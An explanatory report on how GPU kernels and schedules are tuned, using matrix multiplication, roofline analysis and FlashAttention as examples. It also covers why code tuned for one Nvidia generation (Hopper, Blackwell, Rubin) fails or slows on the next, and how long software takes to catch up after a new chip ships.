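# Hardware turnover and the short life of low-level performance optimizations

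## What kernels and schedules are, and what tuning them does

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A model's speed on an accelerator depends heavily on a thin layer of low-level code, which engineers tailor to one particular chip by hand or by automatic search. Tailoring the code can make the same calculation run tens of times faster. But when the chip's maker releases its next design, engineers have to adapt or rewrite much of that code before the new chip runs near its potential.

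The programs in this bottom layer are called kernels. A kernel carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, across many threads of an accelerator at once. According to *Kernel Foundry* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a kernel's speed is highly sensitive to design choices such as block size and memory layout, and depends strongly on the hardware.

Matrix multiplication matters most. *AutoKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) reports that it typically takes 60 to 80% of GPU time in large transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and that a single fast kernel for it may need weeks of expert tuning. In *Matrix Multiplication on Blackwell*, Taha, Liu and Wang (2025) profiled the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two Nvidia B200 chips and found that variants of matrix multiplication took over 83% of the running time. They estimate that making multiplication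 10% faster makes the whole model about 8% faster.

The example in this section multiplies two matrices, each with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns of two-byte numbers. Each entry of the result combines one row of the first matrix with one column of the second, which takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions. The result has 67 million entries, so the total is 2 × 8,192³, or 1.1 trillion operations. The tuning described in the rest of this section does not change that count.

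### Where the arithmetic happens and where the data sits

A GPU consists of many small processors, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The H100, used for the calculations below, has 132. Each SM contains units called tensor cores, which provide most of the chip's speed. A tensor core multiplies two small blocks of numbers and adds the product to a running total in a single instruction, whereas an ordinary arithmetic unit handles one pair of numbers. Taha and colleagues wrote a four-line kernel that doesn't use tensor cores and got 5 trillion operations per second (5 TFLOP/s) from a B200. cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of tuned multiplication kernels, reaches 1,763 TFLOP/s on the same chip.

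Data reaches the tensor cores through several levels of memory. Main memory is the largest, with 80 GB on an H100, and every SM can read it. All SMs also share a 50 MB cache, which keeps recently used data closer by. Each SM has up to 256 KB of its own, which serves partly as shared memory, a scratchpad for threads working on the same piece of a problem. Registers, the last level, hold the few numbers that a single thread is working on. The smaller levels are much faster. Benchmarks of an older Nvidia chip measured about 750 GB per second for main memory and about 12,000 GB per second for shared memory. The B200 adds another level, tensor memory, which holds the tensor cores' running totals. MLC's *GPU Execution Model* explains that on earlier chips those totals usually sat in registers, leaving less room for other data.

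An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from main memory, or about 1.7 trillion numbers at two bytes each. It can perform 989 trillion operations in the same second, so each number fetched has to be used in roughly 590 operations or the tensor cores run short of data. Much of kernel tuning aims to achieve that reuse.

### Two schedules for the same multiplication

A schedule is the set of choices about how a kernel divides its work, places its data and orders its steps. Changing the schedule does not change the result, apart from rounding in the last digits.

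The obvious schedule assigns each entry of the result to one thread, which reads a row and a column from main memory, 32,768 bytes in all. To compute all 67 million entries, the kernel reads 2.2 trillion bytes if no cache helps. The two input matrices together occupy 268 million bytes, so the kernel fetches every number in them 8,192 times. Reading that much takes an H100 about 0.66 seconds, while the arithmetic takes about a thousandth of a second.

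A better schedule works in tiles, which are blocks of a matrix that a kernel loads and processes at one time. Computing a two-by-two square of neighbouring entries together requires reading only two rows and two columns, while four threads working separately read four of each. With tiles of 128 by 128 entries, an SM copies slices of 128 rows and 128 columns into shared memory and uses each number 128 times before discarding it. This cuts the traffic 128-fold, to about 17 billion bytes.

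That is still too much data, since moving it takes 5.2 milliseconds. The rest of the saving comes from the order in which the SMs process the tiles. Suppose the 132 tiles in progress at once form an 11-by-12 block. Together they need 11 bands of rows and 12 bands of columns instead of 132 of each, and the cache the SMs share can supply the repeated reads. If the SMs stay in step and the cache catches every repeated read (real chips fall somewhat short of both), the traffic drops to about 1.6 billion bytes.

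| Schedule on an H100 | Data to and from main memory | Time to move the data | Time for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry at a time, no reuse | 2,200 GB | 656 ms | 1.1 ms |
| Tiles of 128 × 128 | 17.3 GB | 5.2 ms | 1.1 ms |
| Same tiles, neighbours sharing the cache | about 1.6 GB | about 0.5 ms | 1.1 ms |
| Every number moved exactly once | 0.4 GB | 0.12 ms | 1.1 ms |

Simon Boehm did the same counting on real hardware in *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance* (2022), using matrices of 4,092 by 4,092 four-byte numbers on an Nvidia A6000 without tensor cores. His worst case was 548 GB of traffic, the minimum was 268 MB, and cuBLAS moved 500 MB. His first kernel ran at 309 billion operations per second and his last at 21,779 billion, or 94% of cuBLAS. The traffic count alone does not explain why the first kernel was slow. Boehm's profiler showed it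 reading only 15 GB per second from main memory, or about 7.5 GB over its half-second run, because the caches were catching most of the repeated reads. Much of the slowness came from neighbouring threads reading addresses far apart, which kept the hardware from merging their reads into a few large ones. Changing the two lines that assign threads to entries raised the speed from 309 billion to 1,987 billion operations per second. Tiling and later refinements accounted for the rest of the gain.

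### Peak, utilization and the roofline

A chip's peak is the most arithmetic it could do per second, and utilization is the share of that peak a program achieves. The H100's peak for two-byte numbers is 989 TFLOP/s. Jaber and Jaber timed the 8,192-sized multiplication on an H100 with two kernels. PyTorch, the standard framework for building models, used cuBLAS and took 1.68 milliseconds, which is 66% utilization. A simple starter kernel in Triton, a language for writing kernels tile by tile, took 5.77 milliseconds, or 19%. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, puts the usual ceiling on utilization at 80 to 85% of the claimed peak for the H100 and B200, and near 95% for TPUs.

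Roofline analysis estimates the best time a kernel could reach. For each resource of the chip, divide the work the kernel demands of it by the rate at which the resource can supply it. The kernel cannot finish before its busiest resource does:

time ≥ the largest of (work ÷ throughput), over all resources

With two resources, these times are operations divided by peak compute rate and bytes divided by memory bandwidth, shown in the last two columns of the table above. Memory sets the limit in the first two rows, and the tensor cores set it in the third, where reducing memory traffic further would save no time. Other resources add further terms. For instance, attention kernels compute many exponentials, which run on separate, slower units of the chip.

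A kernel approaches this bound only if it overlaps its different kinds of work, fetching the next tile while it multiplies the current one. If it alternates between fetching and multiplying, its time is the sum of the terms instead of the largest. With two terms, the sum is at most twice the bound, which is why How To Scale Your Model recommends optimizing against the bound, the simpler formula.

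Engineers often express this comparison as a ratio. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a kernel performs per byte it moves. ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026) calls the corresponding ratio for the chip, peak speed divided by memory bandwidth, machine balance. For the H100 it is about 295 operations per byte. Below that intensity, memory bandwidth limits the kernel, and the attainable speed rises in proportion to intensity until it reaches the chip's peak, where it stays. A graph of attainable speed against intensity is called a roofline because it slopes up and then levels off like a roof. The tiled schedule has an intensity of 64 when every tile comes from main memory. Moving every number exactly once would raise it to 2,730.

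Some operations can't reach a chip's peak arithmetic speed under any schedule. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* describes a case in which the second matrix has only 128 columns, which is roughly what happens when a language model processes 128 tokens (word fragments) together. The arithmetic shrinks to 17 billion operations, which an H100 could do in 17 microseconds. But the kernel must still read the whole first matrix, and moving 138 MB takes 41 microseconds, so no schedule can get this multiplication above 42% of the chip's peak. The remedies are to process more tokens at once or store the numbers in fewer bytes.

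The roofline can also overestimate performance, because it assumes that there is enough work to occupy the whole chip. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives the extreme counterexample of a single thread that reads 16 bytes and performs 16,000 operations on them. Its arithmetic intensity is very high, but nearly all of the chip is idle. A more common problem is work that divides unevenly across the chip's SMs. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a multiplication splits into exactly 108 tiles, one for each SM on an A100, and the chip finishes them in one round. Widening the matrix from 1,536 columns to 1,544 produces 117 tiles. The nine left over need a second round that takes nearly as long as the first, so half a percent more work roughly doubles the time.

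### What an engineer adjusts

NVIDIA's tutorial *Matmul (Blackwell)* speeds up the 8,192-sized multiplication on a B200 from about 491 TFLOP/s with a minimal kernel to about 1,610 TFLOP/s, level with cuBLAS, in six revisions. The first version already uses the tensor cores, and the revisions mostly improve timing and placement.

*Writing high-performance matrix multiplication kernels for Blackwell*, a guide for JAX, Google's numerical library, shows such revisions one at a time. Its basic kernel reaches 37.6% utilization. Assigning data fetching and the issuing of multiplications to separate groups of threads raises utilization to 45.5%. Writing the results out in strips, so that one strip travels to main memory while the kernel prepares the next, raises it to 55.8%. Having pairs of SMs work on one larger tile, with each SM loading half of the inputs, doubles the arithmetic intensity and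 raises utilization to 59.4%. After two smaller changes the kernel reaches 63.4%, level with cuBLAS, and a better order of tiles, the cache-sharing step from the table above, raises it to 69.4%. The guide warns that these percentages shift with the values in the matrices and that its random test data is among the slower kinds, so figures from different benchmarks are only roughly comparable.

Besides these structural changes, a kernel has numerical settings: the three dimensions of a tile and how many steps ahead the kernel fetches. A larger tile reuses data better, but it takes more shared memory, which leaves room for fewer steps, and there are fewer tiles to spread over the SMs. With tiles of 128 by 128, and slices 64 numbers deep as the JAX guide advises, each step fetched ahead occupies 32 KB. An SM of the B200 has 228 KB of shared memory, so at most seven steps fit, and fewer once the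 results need space too. A chip with a different amount of shared memory or a different number of SMs has different best settings.

Chips differ in these respects. A hardware generation is one design in a maker's line of accelerators. Nvidia's recent generations are Ampere (the A100), Hopper (the H100), Blackwell (the B200) and Rubin, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Meta have their own lines. The A100 has 108 SMs, the H100 has 132 and the B200 has 148. Rubin has 224, according to Nvidia.

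Finished work can lose much of its value when the hardware changes, as Boehm's kernel shows. In *Outperforming cuBLAS on H100*, cudaforfun found that the algorithm, which had come within 6% of cuBLAS on the A6000, reached only 4% of cuBLAS's speed on an H100. Part of the drop probably reflects the tensor cores, which Boehm's kernel never used. Still, cudaforfun needed entirely different algorithms to catch up.

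Programs, including AI coding agents, do a growing share of this tuning. If much of the tuning is lost with each hardware generation, does automating it build up lasting gains, or does it only shorten the lag between a chip's arrival and the time when software uses the chip about as well as it ever will?

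## Why code tuned for one chip fails or slows down on the next

Code tuned for one chip can fail or slow down on a new one for three reasons. The new chip may lack an instruction that a kernel uses, so the kernel does not run. Its units may have different relative speeds, so a schedule that kept them all busy on the old chip leaves some idle. Or the schedule may still suit the new chip but need different numerical settings, such as tile sizes.

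### Code that does not run

Developers write most software for Nvidia's GPUs with CUDA, the company's programming platform. A CUDA program can carry its kernels both as machine code for a particular chip design and as PTX, an intermediate language that resembles assembly code but isn't tied to a particular chip. Nvidia's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* explains that the GPU's driver can translate PTX into machine code when the program runs, so the program also works on GPUs released after its developers compiled it. Engineers call this forward compatibility.

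Nvidia numbers its designs by compute capability, which has a major and a minor part. The A100 is 8.0, the H100 is 9.0, the B200 is 10.0 and the B300, a later version of Blackwell, is 10.3. Up to 8.9, PTX ran on any chip with the same or a higher number, while machine code ran only on chips with the same major number and the same or a higher minor one. Nvidia illustrates this with a small program on a chip of capability 8.9. The program's kernel printed a greeting when the program contained PTX for 7.5. With only machine code for 7.5, the kernel never started, and the program finished without reporting the failure because it had no error checks.

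Nvidia's Hopper GPUs came with a set of specialized instructions, mostly for the tensor cores. According to *Compute Capabilities*, a chapter of Nvidia's CUDA programming guide, later designs may lack these features or change them significantly. To use them, a developer has to compile for a target with the suffix "a", for architecture-specific. The resulting code, whether PTX or machine code, runs only on chips with exactly that compute capability.

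The driver can't simply translate these instructions, probably because the two chips handle matrix multiplication differently. On an H100, a group of 128 threads performs each tensor core multiplication together. It produces 64 rows of results, and the threads keep the running totals in their own registers. On a B200, a single thread launches a multiplication of 128 rows, and the totals go to tensor memory. A Hopper kernel divides work and registers among its threads based on where the totals are stored, so translating it for Blackwell would mean redesigning it.

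Developers can avoid the problem by compiling for the baseline target, which has no suffix and produces PTX that runs on all later chips, but then they give up the special instructions. With Blackwell, Nvidia added a compromise, the suffix "f" for family, which allows the special instructions that several related designs share.

| Compilation target | Instructions it allows | Chips that can run the code |
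|---|---|---|
| compute_90a | All of Hopper's | 9.0 only |
| compute_100 | Baseline set | 10.0 and later |
| compute_100f | Baseline set plus those the family shares | 10.0, 10.3 and 10.7 |
| compute_100a | All of the B200's | 10.0 only |

Rubin has compute capability 10.7, according to NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Adds Windows on Arm Support*. A Blackwell kernel compiled for compute_100f therefore runs on Rubin unchanged, including any tensor core instructions in the family set. Hopper's fast kernels could not run unchanged on Blackwell, so the move to Rubin is less disruptive. The compatibility only works forwards, so code compiled for the B300's family target runs on the B300 and Rubin but not on the B200.

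Many fast kernels can't use this route in their current form. CUTLASS, Nvidia's collection of building blocks for matrix kernels, has build instructions that specify the "a" suffix for both Hopper and the B200. On Rubin, a program built this way uses slower fallback code if its developers included some, and otherwise its kernels don't start. Recompiling for Rubin may be enough, but Nvidia guarantees only the instructions in the family set, so a kernel that relies on others may also need changes to its source.

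To limit such failures, NVIDIA recommends that a program include each kernel as machine code for every chip the developers know about, plus baseline PTX of the newest capability for future chips. If the source uses special instructions, developers also have to write a path without them. The program can then run on a future chip, but it uses the slower path there until someone writes a fast one.

Code that is compatible with a new chip can still fail on it. Since Hopper, Nvidia's chips have had a unit that copies whole tiles between main memory and shared memory, using a descriptor that records a matrix's address and layout. On Blackwell and newer GPUs, kernels that replaced the address in a descriptor could cause intermittent illegal memory accesses. Nvidia fixed this in CUDA 13.5, released in November 2026, but kernels must be recompiled to get the fix, according to the release notes, *CUDA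 Toolkit 13.5* (NVIDIA, 2026). According to the same notes, matrix results in CUDA Tile, Nvidia's tile-based programming system, are not guaranteed to be bit-identical across chips. A test that compares outputs exactly can therefore fail on a new chip even if the kernel is correct.

### Schedules for a different balance of hardware

Attention kernels show what happens when some parts of a chip speed up and others do not. Attention is the step in which a transformer relates each token to the others. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers, often 128 long. Multiplying the queries by the keys gives a score for every pair of tokens. The softmax operation then turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the row's total. A second multiplication uses these weights to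 average the values. The kernel therefore uses the tensor cores for the matrix multiplications and a separate unit for the exponentials.

Tri Dao and colleagues published the first version of FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, in 2022. It computes attention in tiles and never writes the full table of scores to main memory. For 32,768 tokens, that table has 1.07 billion entries, or 2.1 GB at two bytes each, while the queries, keys, values and results together take 34 MB. FlashAttention-2 (2023) also divided the work along the sequence of tokens, which kept more of the chip busy. FlashAttention-3 (2024) adapted the method to Hopper. It assigned data movement and computation to separate groups of threads so the chip's units could work at the same time, and it added support for one-byte numbers.

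FlashAttention-3, the kernel fitted most closely to Hopper, does not run on the B200 because Blackwell lacks Hopper's matrix instructions. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares its new Blackwell kernel with FlashAttention-2, which still runs there.

Even with compatible instructions, the old schedule would have suited the B200 poorly. The tensor cores in each SM went from 4,096 operations per clock cycle on the H100 to 8,192 on the B200, but the exponential unit's throughput stayed at 16 results per cycle and shared memory bandwidth at 128 bytes per cycle. Zadouri and colleagues see this as part of a broader trend in which designers, with similar power and chip area available, put most of the gains into the units that matter most, usually those for matrix multiplication.

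For a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, each a vector of 128 numbers, the two matrix multiplications need 4 × 128³, or 8.4 million, operations. These occupy an SM for 2,048 cycles on the H100 and 1,024 on the B200. Computing the exponentials of the tile's 128 × 128 = 16,384 scores takes 1,024 cycles on either chip. An SM on the B300 computes 32 exponentials per cycle, so it needs only 512 cycles. The table's B300 figures are based on the assumption that its tensor cores process two-byte numbers at the same rate per cycle as the B200's.

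| Chip | Matrix work (cycles) | Exponentials (cycles) | Total with full overlap | Total without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 3,072 |
| B200 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| B300 | 1,024 | 512 | 1,024 | 1,536 |

A kernel that does matrix multiplications and exponentials one after the other can reach 67% tensor core utilization on the H100 but only 50% on the B200. The B200's tensor cores are twice as fast, but they make that kernel only 1.5 times as fast per cycle. If the two kinds of work fully overlap, the H100's exponential unit is idle half the time and can absorb some delays. The B200's exponential unit is always busy, so any cycle it loses lengthens the whole calculation. Shared memory also has little slack on the B200, where reading data from it takes 768 cycles per tile.

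FlashAttention-4 relieves the exponential unit by computing some exponentials on the SM's ordinary arithmetic units. It expresses each exponential as a power of two and splits the exponent into a whole number and a fraction. For 2 to the power of −2.5, these are −3 and 0.5. The whole number costs almost nothing, because a floating-point number stores its power of two in a separate field, and the kernel only has to add −3 to that field. For the fraction *f*, it evaluates a polynomial whose coefficients appear in a companion blog post, also titled *FlashAttention-4*:

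2^f ≈ 1 + 0.6951 f + 0.2276 f² + 0.0771 f³

With *f* = 0.5 the polynomial gives 1.41409, and dividing by 2³ gives 0.17676. The true value is 0.17678. The polynomial's largest error is about 600 times the hardware unit's. This hardly matters, because the kernel then rounds the result to a two-byte format, which can introduce an error more than 40 times as large as the polynomial's. On 99% of inputs the rounded result is within one unit in the last place of what the hardware would have produced.

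The kernel computes only 10 to 25% of each row this way, which cuts the exponential unit's work on the tile above from 1,024 cycles to between 768 and 922. The polynomial needs extra registers, and a thread that runs out of them has to keep data in slower memory, which could cancel the gain. Zadouri and colleagues chose the exact share by experiment, based on the ratio of matrix speed to exponential speed, so the best share depends on the chip.

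The Blackwell kernel also rearranges the work within each SM. Like FlashAttention-3, it alternates between two tiles of queries, so that the tensor cores multiply for one while threads compute the softmax for the other, but the details are specific to Blackwell. On Hopper, four threads share each row of scores and have to exchange data to find the largest, whereas on Blackwell one thread reads a whole row of 128 scores from tensor memory and needs no exchange. But a thread has at most 255 registers, and the scores can take 128 of them and the resulting weights another 64. The kernel therefore stores three quarters of the weights first, so that the second multiplication can start on those, and then stores the rest.

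FlashAttention-4 also does less of the arithmetic that keeps softmax from overflowing. Since *e* to the power of a large score can exceed what a floating-point number can hold, kernels first subtract the largest score in the row. A tiled kernel processes each row in pieces, so it normally has to rescale its running sums whenever it finds a larger score. FlashAttention-4 rescales only if the factor would exceed 256, and otherwise keeps subtracting the old maximum. The final result is the same up to rounding, because the weighted sum and the total that divides it share a common factor that cancels. A separate group of threads does the remaining rescaling, so the softmax threads don't have to wait for it.

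Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how the inputs should change to reduce the model's error. Shared memory is the bottleneck in this pass. For a tile of the same size, Zadouri and colleagues count 2,560 cycles of matrix work, 1,024 of exponentials and 3,328 of shared memory traffic. In their introduction, they say the bottleneck takes 25 to 60% longer than the matrix work in typical attention workloads, but their counts give 30% for the backward pass and a tie for the forward pass. At the H100's matrix rate, the same multiplications would take 5,120 cycles, long enough for that much memory traffic to run alongside them without adding time.

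The kernel reduces the traffic by using Blackwell's paired mode, in which two SMs share one larger tile. One of the five multiplications doesn't divide neatly between the SMs, so they have to exchange intermediate results, which takes 384 cycles. The total still falls to 2,688 cycles, about 5% more than the matrix work alone takes. The H100 has no such mode, so this part of the design could not have come from tuning a kernel written for Hopper, the H100's architecture.

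Zadouri and colleagues timed the kernel on sequences of roughly 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. It reached up to 1,613 TFLOP/s, or 71% utilization. It was up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural network operations, and up to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton kernel. The Triton kernel already used instructions specific to the B200, so using the new instructions was not enough to make a kernel fast. Triton's coarser control over the hardware may explain some of that gap. Nvidia has since added many of the same techniques to cuDNN, which now performs about as well.

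Computing exponentials in software may no longer help on the B300. If the table's assumption holds, the hardware unit needs only half as long for the exponentials as the matrix work takes, as on the H100. Moving some of them to software then saves no time and still uses registers. Overlapping the exponentials with the matrix work is still useful, because without it the tile would take 1,536 cycles instead of 1,024. The companion post describes the share of exponentials computed in software as tunable, so adapting the kernel may only require changing that number. However, the cycle counts leave out ordinary arithmetic and register traffic, so only timing the kernel on a B300 would show whether the best share is zero.

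Rubin changes the balance again. NVIDIA reports that it computes twice as many four-byte exponentials per SM per cycle as the B200, and four times as many two-byte ones. Rubin also doubles tensor core throughput per cycle, but NVIDIA doesn't specify for which number formats, so a Rubin row in the table would be guesswork. FlashAttention-4 computes exponentials in four-byte precision and rounds them afterwards. It could benefit from the doubled rate on Rubin without changes, but someone would have to rewrite its softmax to use the fourfold rate.

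Rubin can also compress the attention scores by keeping only two of every four, which halves the work in both the softmax and the second multiplication. A Blackwell kernel doesn't benefit from this until someone redesigns it. Because discarding nonzero scores changes the result, engineers also have to check that the model still performs as well.

A unit can become slower from one chip to the next even within a compatible family. According to NVIDIA, an SM of the B200 performs one operation on eight-byte numbers for every two on four-byte numbers. The ratio is one to 64 on the B300 and one to four on Rubin. AI models rarely need eight-byte numbers, but scientific programs do, and a program that runs well on the B200 could run many times slower on the B300 without any compatibility error. NVIDIA's remedy, similar to the software exponential, was to emulate the eight-byte arithmetic with fixed-point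 numbers, which improved cuBLAS's performance on it in CUDA 13.4.

### Settings that no longer fit

A kernel that runs correctly and has a sensible schedule can still be slower than necessary because its developers chose the settings for another chip. Suppose a matrix multiplication produces a 1,408 by 1,536 result. Dividing it into 128 by 128 tiles gives 132 tiles, one for each SM of an H100. The same division leaves 16 of the 148 SMs idle on a B200 and 92 of 224 idle on Rubin.

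Narrower tiles of 128 by 96 would divide the result into 176 pieces, which Rubin could still process in one round. If the time for a tile is proportional to its area, that round would take three quarters as long as before. The H100 and the B200 would each need two rounds, so the multiplication would take 1.5 times as long on them. Neither tile size is best on all three chips. Halving the original tiles to 128 by 64 wouldn't help Rubin, because the 264 pieces would need two rounds, each half as long as the original one. This calculation ignores memory traffic, which also changes with tile size.

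The best number of steps to fetch ahead changes too. With 32 KB per step, an SM's shared memory can hold at most five steps on the A100 (up to 164 KB), seven on the B200, and ten on Rubin (328 KB). A kernel with settings for the B200 leaves at least 100 KB unused on Rubin. The reverse mismatch is worse, because a kernel that requests 300 KB on Rubin cannot start on a B200. The tensor cores also process different amounts of data at a time. In NVIDIA's example, a multiplication takes four steps on Blackwell and two on Rubin, which can process twice as much of the inputs' shared dimension in each step.

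Older versions of Nvidia's cuBLAS library contain PTX and run on new GPUs. In a migration guide for Blackwell, Nvidia still strongly recommends upgrading them, because "newer architectures require different optimizations".

NVIDIA provides figures for one such upgrade, to the scan operation in CUB, a library of common parallel operations. A scan computes running totals. On a Blackwell GPU, the previous version of CUB's scan used at most about 50% of the memory bandwidth, and a version redesigned for Blackwell uses up to 92%. Since memory bandwidth limits the speed of a scan, the new version is about 1.8 times as fast. Hardware turnover may explain only part of this gain. The new version relies on the tile-copying unit, which the previous generation, Hopper, already had, so a better scan might have been possible there too.

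The much steeper drop in performance of Boehm's multiplication kernel on the H100 is a poor guide to how much a kernel loses when only its settings are out of date. The kernel lacked tensor core instructions, and no choice of tile size could have made up for that.

Rubin is compatible with Blackwell, but Nvidia has still had to retune code for it. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *英伟达发布 CUDA Toolkit 13.5* reports that CUDA 13.5 updates cuBLAS's matrix multiplication kernels, and the rules that choose among them, for two of Rubin's low-precision number formats. Nvidia says it wants to raise throughput without users having to tune for each matrix size. According to the NVIDIA release notes, CUDA 13.5 also lets developers who use CUB choose the algorithm, and settings such as the number of items per thread, separately for each compute capability.

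Moving to a new chip can also change the compiler. In CUDA 13.5, Blackwell and newer GPUs use a newer version of the compiler's backend, the part that generates low-level code. This version is optional for older GPUs. NVIDIA warns that performance can differ between versions. A developer who moves a kernel from Hopper to Blackwell may therefore get differently optimized code from the same source, and the settings that worked best with the old backend may no longer be the best.

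## How long the lag lasts and how long a chip stays in use

The clearest dates for the lag come from FlashAttention, which has had a new version for each recent Nvidia architecture. Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022, and the first systems shipped that October. FlashAttention-3, the first version optimized for the chip, came out in July 2024. Until then, FlashAttention users on the H100 ran version 2. According to the FlashAttention-3 paper, version 2 reached 35% utilization on the H100, while version 3 reached up to 75%.

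*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training a language model to write CUDA kernels, puts the wait at two years from Hopper's release. The wait was 14 to 18 months if counted from the start of mass H100 deployment. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), an article for the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, dates that start to about January 2023 in one passage and about May 2023 in another.

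Porting FlashAttention to Blackwell took a little over a year. Nvidia's first large shipments came in the quarter that ended in January 2025, Tri Dao showed an early FlashAttention-4 that August, and the paper followed in early 2026. Blackwell users had less to gain from the port, since Nvidia's own cuDNN library was already within a factor of 1.3 of FlashAttention-4's speed.

Attention on a B200 could still be made faster some 20 months after those first large shipments. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a kernel that is 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average. For dense attention, in which every token attends to every other, the kernel subtracts a fixed number from the scores instead of tracking the largest one. It also saves a result from the forward pass to reduce the work in the backward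 pass's innermost loop. The forward pass was 13% faster for dense attention but 1.5% slower for causal attention, in which each token attends only to earlier ones.

Nobody can observe the exact end of the lag, because someone may always find another few percent of performance. But people can observe when performance on fixed hardware, which rises steeply at first, starts to level off, and that is the more useful point to look for.

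### Training on the same chips

The best such curve for training covers the H100. Patel and Nishball report runs of GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, on 128 H100s with successive versions of Nvidia's training software. Between January and December 2024, utilization rose from 34% to 54% with two-byte numbers and from 29.5% to 39.5% with one-byte numbers. By their dating, customers began installing H100s in bulk 8 to 12 months before the series starts, so for most of its first year the chip delivered less than two thirds of its later performance on this task with two-byte numbers.

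Patel and Nishball credit Nvidia's engineers with better fused matrix kernels (a fused kernel does several operations in one pass) and with communication routines that occupy fewer SMs while GPUs exchange results, but they don't say how much each contributed. The series tracks each number format separately, so the gain from software can be separated from the gain from switching formats. The H100's peak for one-byte numbers is twice its peak for two-byte ones, so the December figures correspond to about 782 TFLOP/s for one-byte training and 534 TFLOP/s for two-byte training. Switching to one-byte numbers therefore made training about 1.46 times as fast, and the year's software work made two-byte training about 1.6 times as fast. A team that did both between January and December would have trained 2.3 times as fast on the same chips.

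These numbers come from Nvidia's benchmarking scripts on Nvidia's own cluster, so they are closer to a best case than to what an ordinary customer saw. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s at 41% utilization. The benchmark for the same model, on up to 2,304 H100s with later software, reached about 54%. Some of that difference comes from the overhead of coordinating many more chips in Meta's run.

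The rise then slowed, with performance on a smaller Llama model improving only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025, about two years after mass deployment began. The kernels may have been nearly as good as they would get, but Nvidia's engineers may also have put less effort into them because Blackwell was arriving in the same months.

Blackwell's early problems were mostly outside the kernels. The GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs joined by a copper backplane, which lets them exchange data as if they were one large machine. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that no one had yet completed a large training run on it. The backplane remained unreliable even after long testing, and the tools for diagnosing its faults were underdeveloped. A faster attention kernel doesn't help much when the rack keeps dropping out of the job. Patel and Nishball judged the ramp-up only slightly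 slower than for earlier generations and expected the software to improve considerably by the end of the year.

The series for the GB300, the version of the rack built on the B300, begins later. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* relays Nvidia's figures for training DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, on 256 GPUs. The speed per GPU rose from 1,088 TFLOP/s in November 2025 to 1,648 in June 2026, a gain of about 50% in seven months. Nvidia also compares the 1,648 with 606 TFLOP/s from earlier GB200 results and calls it a threefold gain in a single generation. Much of that gain must come from software, because the newer chip does four-bit arithmetic only about 1.5 times as fast. The remaining factor of 1.8 comes from better code, larger memory and anything else that changed between the two tests.

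The lag also depends on which software a customer uses. Nvidia gets its best figures with its own training library, Megatron Core. On the same model, PyTorch's equivalent, TorchTitan, reached 1,197 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 73% of the Megatron figure, and JAX reached 1,025, or 62%. JAX had improved almost tenfold since January 2026, but that mainly reflects how badly it ran on the GB300 at the start. Patel and Nishball complain about the same delay on the H100, where new performance features went to Nvidia's library first. They wanted PyTorch to have them within a month.

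MLPerf, a benchmark suite to which vendors submit results in rounds, gives a longer record, but the causes of a speedup are harder to separate in its training results. In the June 2025 round, NVIDIA reported that 512 GPUs in GB200 racks trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama model 2.2 times as fast as Hopper GPUs. One round later, it reported that the GB300 was 1.9 times as fast as the GB200 had been, and 4.2 times as fast as Hopper. Between the two rounds, NVIDIA had begun training with four-bit numbers, which it says also raised performance on the Blackwell GPUs customers already had. The 1.9-fold speedup therefore reflects a new chip, a new number format and several months of software work.

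### Serving finished models on the same chips

Software gains are larger and faster in inference, which means running a finished model for users. Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the tensor cores busy. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and most of the time goes to reading memory. An operator can get more total tokens from a GPU by batching more users together, but each user then gets them more slowly. A fair comparison over time therefore holds constant the speed each user sees, which SemiAnalysis calls interactivity.

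SemiAnalysis reruns its open benchmark, InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX), as new software comes out. The table combines results from *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) with an MLPerf comparison from AI Beat (2026), a small website. All the rows are for DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and the MI355X is AMD's rival to the B200.

| Chip | Period | Gain in throughput |
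|---|---|---|
| H200 | October 2025 to February 2026 | None |
| B200, SGLang software | October 2025 to February 2026 | Up to 2 times, at some speeds per user |
| GB200 | A little over one month | 1.2 times |
| MI355X | December 2025 to January 2026 | Up to 2 times |
| B200, MLPerf | About six months to April 2026 | 2.8 times (about 90,000 to 250,634 tokens per second) |

The H200 is the only chip in the table with a mature architecture, and the only one that didn't improve. Patel and colleagues explain that Hopper support was excellent from the first day and already close to the theoretical limit for this task. But that was the first day of their benchmark, more than two years after H100s went into mass deployment. The training series shows that Hopper software still had much room for improvement in its first two years, so the H200 probably stayed flat because its software had already caught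 up by the time the benchmark began.

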